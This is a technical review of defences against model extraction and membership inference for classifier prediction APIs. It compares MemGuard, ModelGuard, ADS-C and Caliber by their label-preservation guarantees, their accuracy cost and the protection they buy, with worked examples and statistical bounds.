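The provider trains its own membership classifier, which uses a score vector to estimate the probability that the input was in the training data. For each query, it then searches for a change to the logits that moves this estimate to 50%. The search uses gradient descent, which takes many small steps to reduce a loss that includes a penalty if another class's logit rises above that of the original top class.

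A penalty makes label changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Jia and colleagues therefore also check the label during the search and continue if it has changed. If the search runs out of steps, the algorithm returns an earlier result instead of the failed one. The solver's quality therefore affects how much protection the provider gets, but not whether the label stays the same.

MemGuard's distance budget is looser than its label rule because it holds only on average. If the search finds a perturbation at an ℓ1 distance of 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the provider applies the perturbation with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and otherwise returns the clean vector. The expected distance is then 0.5, but every perturbed answer is 0.8 from the clean scores. The provider derives the random choice from the query, so repeating a query gives the same answer.

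Jia and colleagues compared this with defences that change how the provider trains the model. One of them, model stacking, combines three classifiers trained on separate data. It changed 56.3% of predicted labels on a dataset of location check-ins, 37.9% on hospital records and 18.3% on tissue images.

### ModelGuard, 2024

Tang and colleagues put the label rule and the distance budget on the same footing. For every answer they require

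Σᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε, and the same top class in q as in p,

with q a valid probability vector. Neither condition implies the other. A distance of 0.02 can change a label, as an earlier example showed. Conversely, turning a completely certain answer over 100 classes into a nearly uniform one can keep the label while moving the scores by almost 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.

ModelGuard offers two ways to meet these conditions. One, ModelGuard-W, finds each answer by solving a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. It moves as much probability as the budget allows from classes that had high probability under the clean model to ones that had low probability. A linear programme can require one number to be at least as large as another, but not strictly larger, so the top class is allowed to tie with others.

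The optimum uses up that slack. For the clean vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 0.4, the solution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At a budget of 0.5 it is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), a tie between the most likely class and the least likely one. A tie appears at the latest when the budget reaches the gap between the highest and lowest clean probabilities, which is always below 1. It appears at a smaller budget if the two highest probabilities are close. For (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), a budget of 0.1 already gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The main tests used a budget of 1.0, at which the programme as written always produces a tie. Measured accuracy still equalled clean accuracy on all four datasets, so the software presumably settled ties in favour of the original class.

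In ModelGuard-S, the provider keeps a separate list of score vectors for each top class and does no optimisation. For each query, the provider searches the list that matches the query's top class and returns the first vector within distance ε of the clean one. If there is none, it returns the clean vector and adds it to the end of the list.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and the first cat picture scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, fox and dog. The provider returns these scores unchanged and stores them. The next cat picture scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), at a distance of 0.4, so the provider returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again. A third scores (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), at a distance of 0.6, so it becomes a new entry. Every stored vector gives cat the highest score, so the label can't change, and no answer is more than ε from the clean scores. However, the second customer gets the wrong runner-up, because the clean model scored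 dog above fox.

### ADS-C and its cap

Ullah and Khojasteh start from a penalty that moves the scores of some other classes towards the top class's score at a constant rate as the penalty's strength, λ, increases. Each input has a flip threshold, the value of λ at which another class's score first equals the top class's. Their final method, ADS-C, calculates this threshold for every query and sets λ just below it.

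Let gⱼ be the gap in logits between the top class and rival j, and cⱼ the rate at which the rival closes it. The provider chooses a requested strength λ and a floor m, the lead in logits that it wants every top class to keep. They use m = 0.05. For each rival with a positive cⱼ, the provider computes

(gⱼ − m) / cⱼ,

which is the strength at which that rival would be exactly m behind. The served strength λ(x) is the smallest of these values, except that it is never below 0 or above λ. If no rival is gaining, the input gets the full λ.

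Suppose the top class leads two rivals by 3 and 5 logits, the rivals gain 10 and 20 logits on it per unit of strength, and the provider requests λ = 0.5. Without the cap, the gaps would become 3 − 5 = −2 and 5 − 10 = −5, and the second rival would win. To keep a margin of at least 0.05, the strength can be at most (3 − 0.05)/10 = 0.295 for the first rival and (5 − 0.05)/20 = 0.2475 for the second. The provider uses the smaller value, 0.2475, which leaves margins of 0.525 and 0.05.

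### Why the label cannot change

Ullah and Khojasteh's Proposition 1 applies to every input with a unique top class. After the cap, that class still leads every other class j by at least the smaller of m and gⱼ. Both are positive, so the predicted label does not change.

Softmax preserves differences between log-scores, so the served lead over rival j is exactly gⱼ − λ(x)cⱼ. If cⱼ is zero or negative, the lead is at least gⱼ.

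If cⱼ is positive and gⱼ is at least m, the cap keeps λ(x) at or below (gⱼ − m)/cⱼ. The rival's gain, λ(x)cⱼ, is then at most gⱼ − m, which leaves a lead of at least m. If cⱼ is positive but gⱼ is less than m, (gⱼ − m)/cⱼ is negative, so the served strength is 0 and the lead stays at gⱼ. The top class remains strictly ahead in every case.

The cap is also as large as possible. If it is below the requested strength, any higher value would bring the rival that determines it closer than the proposition allows.

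The argument doesn't depend on the attacker, the quality of the proxy model or the kind of input. Even if the penalty were nonsense and the defence gave no protection, no predicted label would change, so accuracy would stay the same.

Accuracy differed by at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ percentage points across the 360 test configurations, which is rounding error. Accuracy can stay the same when label changes cancel out, but Ullah and Khojasteh also compared the labels directly on 50,000 queries for each CIFAR dataset, at strengths of 2 and 3, and found no differences.

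The cap reduces the served strength only a little when the requested strength λ is low. At λ = 0.5, the average served strength was 0.44 on CIFAR-100 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. At λ = 2 on CIFAR-100, the average was about 1.0 because many more inputs hit the cap. Raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.2 lowered this average only from 1.028 to 1.009.

### Was ADS-C the first?

ModelGuard-S guarantees that each query keeps its top label, because it only returns vectors from the list for the predicted class. The label-keeping variant of prediction poisoning guarantees the same whenever the poison's weight is below 1. Ullah and Khojasteh incorrectly write that none of the earlier perturbation defences they list, including prediction poisoning and ModelGuard, has this guarantee. MemGuard had a per-query label rule in 2019, though against a different attack.

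The table assumes that the clean vector has a single top class.

| Defence | How the label rule enters | Can the served scores tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid (2018) | a goal, absent from the formula | yes, and strong settings can change the label |
| MAD-argmax (2019) | the poison never favours a rival | yes, if the poison replaces the clean vector |
| MemGuard (2019) | a test during the search | only by coincidence |
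| ModelGuard-W (2024) | the top class must at least draw level | yes, at large budgets always |
| ModelGuard-S (2024) | a separate list for each class | no |
| ADS-C (2026) | a cap on each input's strength | no |

They also call ADS-C, to their knowledge, the first antidistillation defence for classification with a utility cost of exactly zero. That may be true if "antidistillation" means methods derived from antidistillation sampling and "utility" means label accuracy. The claim is false in a broader sense, because an API that returns only the top-1 label also loses no accuracy, and neither do ModelGuard-S and the other exact methods.

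ADS-C is new in combining a strict margin with a formula, so it needs no search. It guarantees that the predicted label leads by a stated margin, rather than merely ranking first, and applies as much of the penalty as that margin permits.

### Ties and rounding

Proposition 1 does not cover inputs on which two classes tie for the highest clean score. The clean model has no single label to preserve there, so whether the label changes depends on a tie-breaking rule. Exact ties are rare in ordinary arithmetic but become more common if the provider stores scores with few digits.

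Rounding after the defence can also undo the guarantee. Tang and colleagues give the vector (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31), which becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) at one decimal place. The clean vector already had a two-way tie, and rounding adds a third class to it. Rounding also creates a tie in the worked example for ADS-C, where the served probabilities of the top class (0.393) and its closer rival (0.374) both round to 0.4.

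If the top class leads by 0.05 logits, the rival's probability is at most 95.1% of the top one. When scores are rounded to two decimal places, the top class is sure to stay ahead only if its served probability is above about 0.205. With three decimal places, the threshold is about 0.0205. A provider that rounds its scores should check the label after rounding, or send the clean label as a separate field.

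### Customers who read the scores

A defence that keeps the top label can still reorder the other classes. In the worked example, the clean probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, and the served ones are 0.393, 0.233 and 0.374, so the class with the lowest clean probability becomes a close second. Anyone who uses the top five classes, or shows a user the second-best guess, may get a worse answer.

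Confidence also falls when the cap takes effect, because the closest rival ends up at most 0.05 logits behind and the top class can have a served probability of at most 51.3%. At λ = 3 the uncapped penalty changes at least 64% of labels on CIFAR-100 and 77.6% on CIFAR-10, and ADS-C must cap all of those inputs. If a hospital sent every answer with less than 60% confidence to a doctor, at least those shares of similar traffic would go to review, although the clean CIFAR-10 model is almost certain of most of its answers.

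The worked example has a KL divergence of 0.73, a little below the 0.8 to 0.9 that ADS-C averages on CIFAR-100. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that the perturbation harms almost only attackers, but they assume that honest customers read the label. Tang and colleagues assume the opposite.

Other label-preserving defences also distort the probabilities they return. Lee and colleagues report that Reverse Sigmoid adds 1.26 nats of noise per query on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Orekondy and colleagues compared the entropy of served vectors, a measure of how evenly they spread probability, at an ℓ1 distance of 1.0 on MNIST. Reverse Sigmoid averaged 3.02 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32 for a uniform vector, and MAD-argmax averaged 1.79.

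Tang and colleagues tested how well the scores can be used to spot inputs unlike the training data, by their low top probability. They measured the chance that a familiar input gets a higher top probability than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is guessing. With ModelGuard-S, this chance stayed at 80% or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 70% or more for budgets up to 1.5. It is 50% for an API that returns only labels, because all its answers carry the same confidence.

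### What the labels still reveal

If a provider promises to keep every label, attackers know that every label they receive is genuine. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tests the strongest possible form of MemGuard, which may change the scores in any way that keeps the label. On four datasets, attacks that read the scores had identified training records with 59.9% to 92.6% accuracy, and MemGuard reduced them all to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Attacks that used only the labels worked as well as before. No label-preserving defence can stop these attacks, because it doesn't change the labels they rely on.

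ADS-C reveals slightly more, because an attacker who knows the method knows that inputs with margins below the floor usually get clean scores. At λ = 3, the provider returns 0.4% of answers unperturbed. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore propose two ways to weaken the promise by a known amount, both off by default.

### Two ways to relax the cap

With random enforcement, the provider applies the cap to each input with probability q and otherwise uses the full requested strength. It fixes the choice for each input in advance, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. The expected accuracy drop is (1 − q) times the uncapped defence's drop. The provider can estimate this from flip thresholds before deployment.

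If the provider sets a minimum strength λ_min, it serves every input at that strength or more, even when the cap is lower. Labels then change on exactly the inputs whose flip threshold is at most λ_min. The accuracy drop is at most the share of such inputs, F(λ_min).

The predictions for random enforcement below are (1 − q) times the measured drop without a cap. The predictions for the minimum strength use the flip thresholds that Ullah and Khojasteh report. The threshold is below a strength of about 0.02 for 1% of CIFAR-100 inputs and below 0.12 for 5%. On CIFAR-10, it is below 0.09 for 1% of inputs.

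| Setting | Dataset | Predicted drop (points) | Measured drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, λ = 3 | CIFAR-100 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| q = 0.9, λ = 3 | CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| q = 0.9, λ = 10 | CIFAR-100 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| q = 0.3, λ = 10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| λ_min = 0.05, λ = 3 | CIFAR-100 | at most a limit between 1 and 5 | 0.30 |
| λ_min = 0.05, λ = 3 | CIFAR-10 | at most 1 | 0.16 |

The predictions for random enforcement match the measured accuracies about as closely as they could. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of which images lose the cap would by itself move the first result by about a quarter of a percentage point. A close match is expected, since the calculation only averages two known accuracies.

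At the minimum strength, the limit is at least three times the measured drop on CIFAR-100. The affected inputs have narrow margins, so the clean model was already wrong on many of them. Ullah and Khojasteh put the net accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 at about half the gross loss. At the minimum strength, their thresholds imply that the net loss is less than a third of the share of labels changed.

Random enforcement is much harder on the customers it affects. At λ = 3 on CIFAR-100, the uncapped defence is right only 7.2% of the time, so a customer whose photo falls in the randomly chosen tenth will nearly always get a wrong label, and will get the same one on every retry. This can happen even to photos that the clean model classified with near certainty. A minimum strength of 0.05 also causes repeatable errors, but only on inputs where a rival label was already close enough for so small a perturbation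 to change the prediction.

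## How much protection can a given accuracy cost buy?

A provider that gives up some accuracy wants an attacker to lose more than its customers do. Ullah and Khojasteh measure this with an exchange rate, the percentage points of accuracy lost by the attacker's copy (the surrogate) divided by the points lost by the service. The surrogate's loss is the accuracy gap between a copy trained on undefended answers and one trained on defended answers. They treat a rate of 1, where both sides lose equally, as break-even, since a provider could do about as well by deploying a worse model.

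The protection gained for a given loss in the defended model's accuracy depends on the attacker as well as the defence. A surrogate trained directly on the served scores may lose far more accuracy than one trained with a correction for the defence or without the scores.

### Defences that change labels

Unmodified antidistillation sampling can change the predicted label. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 0.5, it lowered the service's accuracy by 12.2 points and the surrogate's by 5.9, so the surrogate lost 0.48 points for each point the service lost. Caliber's Gaussian noise, calibrated to keep 75% of clean accuracy, lowered a CIFAR-100 service's accuracy by 16.8 points and that of three surrogates by 8.6 to 10.8 points.

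The attacker in the Caliber tests had 25,000 images that were not used to train the service's model and sent each one to the service once. On MMLU, the attacker sent 12,042 questions and used the answers to train three smaller models from the same family as the service's model.

| Defence and setting | Service loses (points) | Surrogate loses (points) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation, CIFAR-100, λ = 0.5 | 12.2 | 5.9 | 0.48 |
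| Antidistillation, CIFAR-100, λ = 3 | 64.0 | 43.1 | 0.67 |
| Antidistillation, CIFAR-10, λ = 0.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 0.85 |
| Antidistillation, Tiny-ImageNet, λ = 1 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Caliber, CIFAR-100, 85% kept | 9.7 | 3.8 to 5.9 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Caliber, CIFAR-100, 75% kept | 16.8 | 8.6 to 10.8 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Caliber, MMLU, 75% kept | 18.9 | 3.5 to 4.9 | 0.19 to 0.26 |

None of these rates reaches 1. With Caliber at the 75% setting, the CIFAR-100 service was right 47.2% of the time, and the surrogates scored 49.3%, 50.2% and 51.5%. Each surrogate was more accurate than the answers it was trained on. The noise on one picture is unrelated to the noise on the next, so training on thousands of pictures averages part of it away.

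With antidistillation sampling, all of the service's accuracy loss comes from changed labels. On CIFAR-100, the service lost 12.2 points and the surrogate lost 5.9. Ullah and Khojasteh compared this with ADS-C at the same strength, which caps the perturbation so that no label changes. The surrogate still lost 2.8 points under ADS-C, so changed labels accounted for the other 3.1, or about 0.25 points for each point the service lost. When a label has only just changed, the top two scores are nearly equal, so the customer gets a wrong answer but the surrogate learns from almost the same vector as before.

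The MMLU rates look worst partly because those surrogates could already answer many of the questions. They scored 44.1%, 59.0% and 64.2% before any copying, and undefended answers raised these scores by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points. At the 75% setting, the smallest model gained 2.3 points and the other two ended slightly below their starting scores. The defence therefore removed two thirds of the gain from copying for the smallest model and all of it for the other two.

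Caliber also perturbs only the answers to flagged accounts. If the detector wrongly flags one honest query in 100, honest customers lose about 0.17 points on average at the 75% setting, and the rate against a flagged attacker rises to between 50 and 65. But each wrongly flagged customer loses 16.8 points, and the rate is zero if the detector misses the attacker.

### Why accurate labels always teach

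An API that returns accurate labels is a labelling service, and anyone can train a classifier on labelled examples. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the served label on a share e of customers' inputs, and the defence changes a share s of the clean labels. If the surrogate differs from the clean model on some input, then either the surrogate differs from the served label there or the served label differs from the clean one. Hence

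surrogate's disagreement with the clean model ≤ e + s.

If the defence changes 1% of labels and the surrogate reproduces 90% of the served ones, the surrogate agrees with the clean model on at least 89% of inputs. If the defence changes no labels, the surrogate disagrees with the clean model only where it fails to reproduce the served labels. How often that happens depends on how many queries the attacker can send, how well those queries resemble customers' inputs, and how hard the task is to learn.

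ADS-C shows both sides of this. The surrogates below learned from one query per training image, or 50,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Surrogate accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on undefended scores | 47.34 | 81.44 | 47.84 |
| Trained on ADS-C scores, λ = 3 | 29.95 | 51.80 | 34.51 |
| Trained on labels alone | 47.01 | 81.55 | not reported |

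Against an attacker who insists on using the scores, ADS-C lowered surrogate accuracy by 17.4, 29.6 and 13.3 points without reducing the service's accuracy. The unmodified defence would have had to reduce service accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points to do the same damage.

An attacker who switches from undefended scores to labels loses 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, less than the typical variation between training runs (0.4 to 0.6 points), and nothing measurable on CIFAR-10. Undefended scores gave almost no advantage over labels because the models were so confident that their probability vectors were nearly all zeros and ones. Ullah and Khojasteh correctly conclude that their defence, ADS-C, reverses the incentive to learn from scores for these models, but the advantage it removed on CIFAR-100 was only about 0.3 points.

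Scores can help an attacker more than that. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened the undefended CIFAR-100 scores with a temperature of 4, surrogate accuracy rose by 4.7 points. If the attacker chooses sensibly between training on scores and training on labels, no label-preserving defence can lower the surrogate's accuracy by more than the gap between the two.

### ModelGuard against stronger attacks

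Tang and colleagues measured this gap on four datasets, including Caltech256 (photos of everyday objects) and CUB200 (bird species). They ran twelve attacks on each defence, seven using 50,000 natural images from a different dataset and five using synthetic images. The surrogate had the same architecture as the service's model. Some attacks tried to undo the perturbation before training the surrogate.

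ModelGuard-W, which uses optimisation, and ModelGuard-S, which uses stored vectors, both had an ℓ1 budget of 1.0. The table gives the highest surrogate accuracy that any of the twelve attacks achieved.

| Accuracy (%) | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service, with or without these defences | 85.7 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 93.7 |
| Best surrogate, clean scores | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
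| Best surrogate, Reverse Sigmoid | 82.8 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| Best surrogate, prediction poisoning | 82.8 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 87.2 |
| Best surrogate, ModelGuard-W | 80.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 85.6 |
| Best surrogate, ModelGuard-S | 75.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 85.4 |
| Best surrogate, labels only | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |

Seeing the scores gave an attacker an extra 18 points on CUB200, 7.2 on Caltech256, 4.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. ModelGuard-S removed nearly all of that gain without reducing accuracy, and it still returned scores that customers could use to spot unfamiliar inputs.

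ModelGuard-S can't protect better than an API that returns only labels, because its labels are the clean ones and an attacker can ignore the scores. Its results on three datasets are still 0.6 to 1.5 points better, but the tests against it did not include the attack that worked best against labels alone, which would work equally well on its labels. The ModelGuard-S figures for those datasets are therefore too optimistic, and the labels-only row is the better estimate.

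The measured protection depends heavily on the attack used. Against ModelGuard-W on Caltech256, a surrogate trained directly on the served scores reached 56.0%, 27 points below the undefended result. The best attack reached 80.8%, which left only 2.2 points of protection. The protection from prediction poisoning also fell, from 16.8 points to 0.2. Both defences would have looked strong if the exchange rate between accuracy and protection had been based on the simplest attack.

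Tang and colleagues also included Adaptive Misinformation, which returns misleading answers to inputs that look unlike the training data. It lowered the service's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The best surrogate lost at most 0.7 points, and on CUB200 it gained 0.3. The highest of the four exchange rates was 0.57.

### A limit on recovering the clean scores

ModelGuard-S rests on a bound that covers every method of undoing the perturbation. Let the attacker hold N answers over C classes, and let h be the conditional entropy of the clean scores given the served ones, which measures how much uncertainty about the clean scores remains. Tang and colleagues prove that the attacker's expected squared error, summed over all the scores, is at least

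(NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC).

The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. High remaining entropy therefore implies a large remaining variance, and no estimate can have an expected squared error below that variance.

Suppose the attacker knows only that a single score lies in an interval of width 0.2, with every value equally likely. Then h = ln 0.2, and the bound is 0.04/17.1, or about 0.0023. The attacker's best guess is the middle of the interval, which has an expected squared error of 0.04/12, or about 0.0033. The bound is below this error, as it should be, and fairly close to it.

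When the bound is applied to a classifier, it is zero unless one class is left out of the calculation. Probabilities sum to one, so the last score follows from the others and the conditional entropy is minus infinity. The bound is also zero for any answer that ModelGuard-S returns unperturbed, which happens whenever it stores a new vector. The bound is informative for answers that reuse an older vector.

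Tang and colleagues did not calculate the bound for their trained models, but used the number of stored vectors as a rough guide to h. With more stored vectors, the attacker recovered the clean scores more closely and trained a better surrogate. But an attacker who recovers the scores poorly can still train a good surrogate when every label is correct, as the labels-only results show.

### Wrong labels, with and without a pattern

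*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* proves that making some labels wrong at random may give no protection against extraction. Suppose a provider flips each label of a two-class model with probability c. A surrogate that gives the clean label on an input disagrees with the served label with probability c, and a surrogate that gives the other label disagrees with it with probability 1 − c. When c is below one half, the surrogate with the fewest disagreements is therefore an exact copy of the clean model. At c = 0.1, the labels customers receive match the clean model's 10 percentage points less often, but the attacker's surrogate still matches it on every input.

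This requires unlimited queries, a type of model that can represent the provider's model exactly, and training that finds the best fit. The flip probability may vary between inputs but must be below one half for every input.

The same paper shows that a provider can break even by answering with a fair coin toss inside some region of the input space and truthfully elsewhere. If some other model gives the opposite label throughout the region and matches the clean model outside it, the attacker can't tell from the answers which of the two the provider has. If the region contains 20% of queries, customers get the wrong label on 10% of queries. The attacker's copy is either perfect or wrong on 20%, which also averages 10%.

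The paper presents boundary differential privacy, which randomises labels near the decision boundary, as an example of this coin toss. In earlier experiments with that defence, agreement after 1,000 queries was about 90% for customers and about 62% for the copy, and by 20,000 queries both were close to 80%. Despite this apparent break-even, the copy should overtake the service and approach the clean model with enough queries. The flip probability at the setting used, ε = 0.01, is 46.5%, not 50%, so the result about random mistakes applies.

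Finite attackers do much worse than this theory allows. Wang and colleagues tested an API that returned only labels, using Caliber's internal noise to reduce the service's accuracy to about 47%. A surrogate trained on one defended label per image reached 44.9%, compared with 60.5% when trained on undefended labels. If the clean model was as accurate as in their main test, the exchange rate was about 0.9.

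Mistakes that follow a pattern reduce a surrogate's accuracy even more. When Ullah and Khojasteh removed ADS-C's cap on a random tenth of CIFAR-100 inputs at λ = 3, the service lost 6.4 points of accuracy. Surrogates trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, and those trained on scores fell to 25.9%. An attacker would therefore choose labels, and the surrogate would lose 1.35 points for each point the service lost. The corresponding figure on CIFAR-10 is 1.07.

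The same proxy model produces all the wrong labels, so similar pictures get similar wrong labels, and a surrogate learns them as though they were correct. The advantage shrinks as the provider applies the cap to fewer inputs. With the cap on 70% of inputs, the rate is 1.02 on both datasets. With the cap on 30%, it is 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The advantage might also shrink with more queries, because nine in ten labels are still correct at the best setting, and in a larger sample they would more easily outweigh the wrong ones.

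### Squared error instead of accuracy

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, prove how the attacker's loss grows with the number of queries, mainly for models that return a number. The service's accuracy cost, U, is the average squared difference between the clean and served answers. The attacker's loss is the average squared difference between the copy and the clean model when the attacker uses the best available learning method on the hardest function in a given class.

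Their theorems assume that customers and attackers draw queries independently from the same distribution, that the d input features lie between 0 and 1, that no region of that space is nearly empty, and that the model's output changes smoothly. The table uses the version in which the output changes at most in proportion to the change in the input. The last column uses d = 2, U = 0.01 and n = 10,000 queries, and sets every unknown constant to one, so it shows only relative sizes.

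| What the provider adds | Attacker's squared error, in order of magnitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n^(−2/d) | 0.0001 |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | 0.001 |
| Correlated noise, γ = 0.25 | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) + U·n^(−γ) | 0.002 |
| The same constant every time | U | 0.01 |

Independent noise adds 0.01 to the customer's error but only 0.001 to the attacker's, and the attacker's added error keeps falling with more queries. Theorem 1 proves this for attackers who predict by averaging the answers to the nearest queries, and Theorem 3 extends it to every learning method. Theorem 5 uses correlated noise, where the correlation between the noise in two answers k queries apart falls only as k^(−γ). Averaging reduces this noise more slowly, which leaves the attacker with a larger error.

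A constant shift does best in the table, and Theorem 1 proves that no defence with the same U can do better, in order of magnitude, against attackers who average neighbours. Nobody can detect the shift from the answers alone. A few true outcomes would reveal it, but the theorem assumes the attacker has none.

Theorem 2 shows that the provider can do better than break even against an attacker who fits polynomials and chooses the degree by a standard criterion. The provider adds a perturbation that looks like a higher-degree polynomial, and the attacker overfits to it. The ratio of the attacker's loss to U can then grow without limit as the number of queries rises. In simulations with a quadratic function, this was the only one of five options tested for which the attacker lost more than the service. This defence requires the provider to know the attacker's method. Its algorithm also calculates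 the perturbation from all the queries together, so an API that answers each query as it arrives could not use it as written.

### From squared error to changed labels

The squared error in a two-class classifier's probabilities limits how many labels can change, though a customer may care little about the error itself. Let p be the clean probability of one class, q the served probability, and U the average of (q − p)². The label changes only if p and q are on opposite sides of ½, which requires |q − p| ≥ |p − ½|.

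Pick any distance γ. If p is at least γ from ½, changing the label costs a squared error of at least γ². At most a share U/γ² of all inputs can pay that much before the average exceeds U. The remaining changes must be on inputs within γ of ½. Therefore

share of changed labels ≤ U/γ² + share of inputs with p within γ of ½,

and the accuracy drop is no larger.

Suppose U = 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.05, and 4% of inputs have p within 0.2 of ½. With γ = 0.2, the bound is 6.25% + 4%, about 10.3%. The provider can choose γ to minimise the bound. If the share of inputs with p within γ of ½ is proportional to γ, the minimum is 8.8%, at γ = 0.29. This minimum is proportional to the cube root of U, so halving it requires an eightfold reduction in squared error.

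A defence that concentrates its changes on a few inputs could come close to this limit. A constant shift of 0.05 has the same U, but it changes labels only on inputs whose output is within 0.05 of ½, at most 1% of inputs in this example. An attacker's copy that inherits the shift also gets about 1% of labels wrong, so a defence can break even in squared error with almost no loss of accuracy for the defender or the attacker.

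Wang, Yang and Ding also tested a classifier of toxic comments, trained on more than 100,000 examples. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to make a copy with 85% accuracy. Their defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and adds a constant δ to the logarithm of its probability. The copies then put nearly every comment in the same class. The service's own label changes whenever the other class was ahead by less than δ logits. If most comments are harmless, all of the service's new errors are toxic comments labelled as harmless, and averaging accuracy over all comments makes this harm look small.

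### What repeated queries cost

An attacker can average out independent noise by querying the same input several times. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries this takes under Caliber. They define the noise level v as the variance divided by the squared median margin, so averaging M answers with fresh noise reduces the level to v/M. They prove in Proposition 2 that no other method has a smaller worst-case error, so reducing the noise to a usable level u takes at least v/u queries. At v = 1, an attacker who can tolerate a level of 0.1 needs at least ten queries for that input.

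For a CIFAR-100 service at the 75% setting, the measured surrogates improved steadily as the number of queries per image grew. The rates assume the 16.8-point loss from the main test. The undefended surrogate scored 60.5%.

| Queries per image | Surrogate accuracy (%) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 59.2 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 60.4 | 0.01 |

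With noise derived from the input, the surrogate stayed at 50.3% even with 16 queries per image.

The proposition applies to recovering the clean logits of one input without prior knowledge of them. An attacker can copy the model without recovering any clean logits, because training combines the answers to many inputs. This is how the surrogates in the first table made up for about 40% of the service's loss with one query per image. Wang and colleagues describe the number of queries needed to copy a model as an open problem. Deriving the noise from the input doesn't solve that problem either, since a slightly different input gets new noise.

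### Defences that only watch the queries

A provider could instead leave the answers alone and try to detect copying from the queries. Karchmer (2022) formally defines completeness and soundness for these defences. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model.

The two requirements conflict when an attacker's queries follow the same distribution as customers' queries. Any test based on queries alone must then treat both groups alike, so a complete defence also gives the attacker accurately labelled examples. The model is then safe only if it is hard to learn from those examples. Karchmer's argument for provable security therefore assumes that learning is computationally hard on average.

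That assumption is hard to make for an ordinary classifier, because the provider trained its own model on labelled examples, and an attacker with as many good examples should be able to do roughly the same. Limits on the number of queries can still protect a model whose task needs a lot of data. On CUB200, a surrogate trained on one label for each of 50,000 photos from another dataset reached 49.1% accuracy, 33 points below the service's accuracy.

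## Which assumptions must hold for a bound to survive real traffic?

A provider usually estimates a defence's accuracy loss on a few thousand validation inputs, then deploys it for customers who may send millions of queries. The estimate holds for those queries if the provider tested enough inputs and those inputs resemble what customers send. For defences that perturb only suspicious queries, the loss also depends on how often the provider mistakes an honest customer for a thief.

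### From a test set to future queries

Suppose a defence changes 10 labels out of 2,000, or 0.5%. If those inputs are a random sample of the traffic, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 3 points at 95% confidence, so the true share could be as high as 3.5%. The inequality is loose for rare events because it also covers shares near 50%, where estimates vary the most between samples. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 0.9%.

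A defence that changes no labels in a test of 2,000 inputs may still change some in real traffic. If the true share of changed labels is p, the chance of seeing none in the test is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.15%. The provider can therefore rule out shares above 0.15% with 95% confidence, but a share of 0.15% would mean 1,500 changed labels in a million queries. To rule out shares above 0.01% with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 inputs with no changed labels.

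These figures assume that the provider chose the strength of the defence before looking at the test inputs. If a provider tries 20 strengths and picks the one with the lowest measured accuracy loss, that measurement will tend to understate the true loss. Covering all 20 with the union bound widens the Hoeffding margin from 3.0 to 4.1 points. Using flip thresholds avoids this wider margin, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in the estimate of F(λ), the share of labels changed at strength λ, for every λ at once. With 2,000 inputs, its margin is also 3.0 points.

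Related inputs give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 2,000 images are frames from ten videos, neighbouring frames have nearly the same scores and tend to flip together. The sample is then closer to ten independent observations than to 2,000, so the true margin of error is much wider than any of these formulas give.

### When customers send different inputs

Perturbations mostly change labels that have narrow margins, so a defence loses more accuracy when customers send more inputs whose top two labels are nearly tied. Software can use a low top probability to spot unfamiliar inputs because they often produce these near-ties.

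The share of labels that the noise changes depends a good deal on the mix of margins in the traffic. When Wang and colleagues cut a CIFAR-100 model to 75% of its clean accuracy, the noise changed 42.6% of labels overall, but 72.8% in the fifth of inputs with the narrowest margins. If such inputs made up two fifths of a customer's traffic, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the noise would change about 50% of that customer's labels. On MMLU, the same calculation gives a rise from 39.1% to about 44%.

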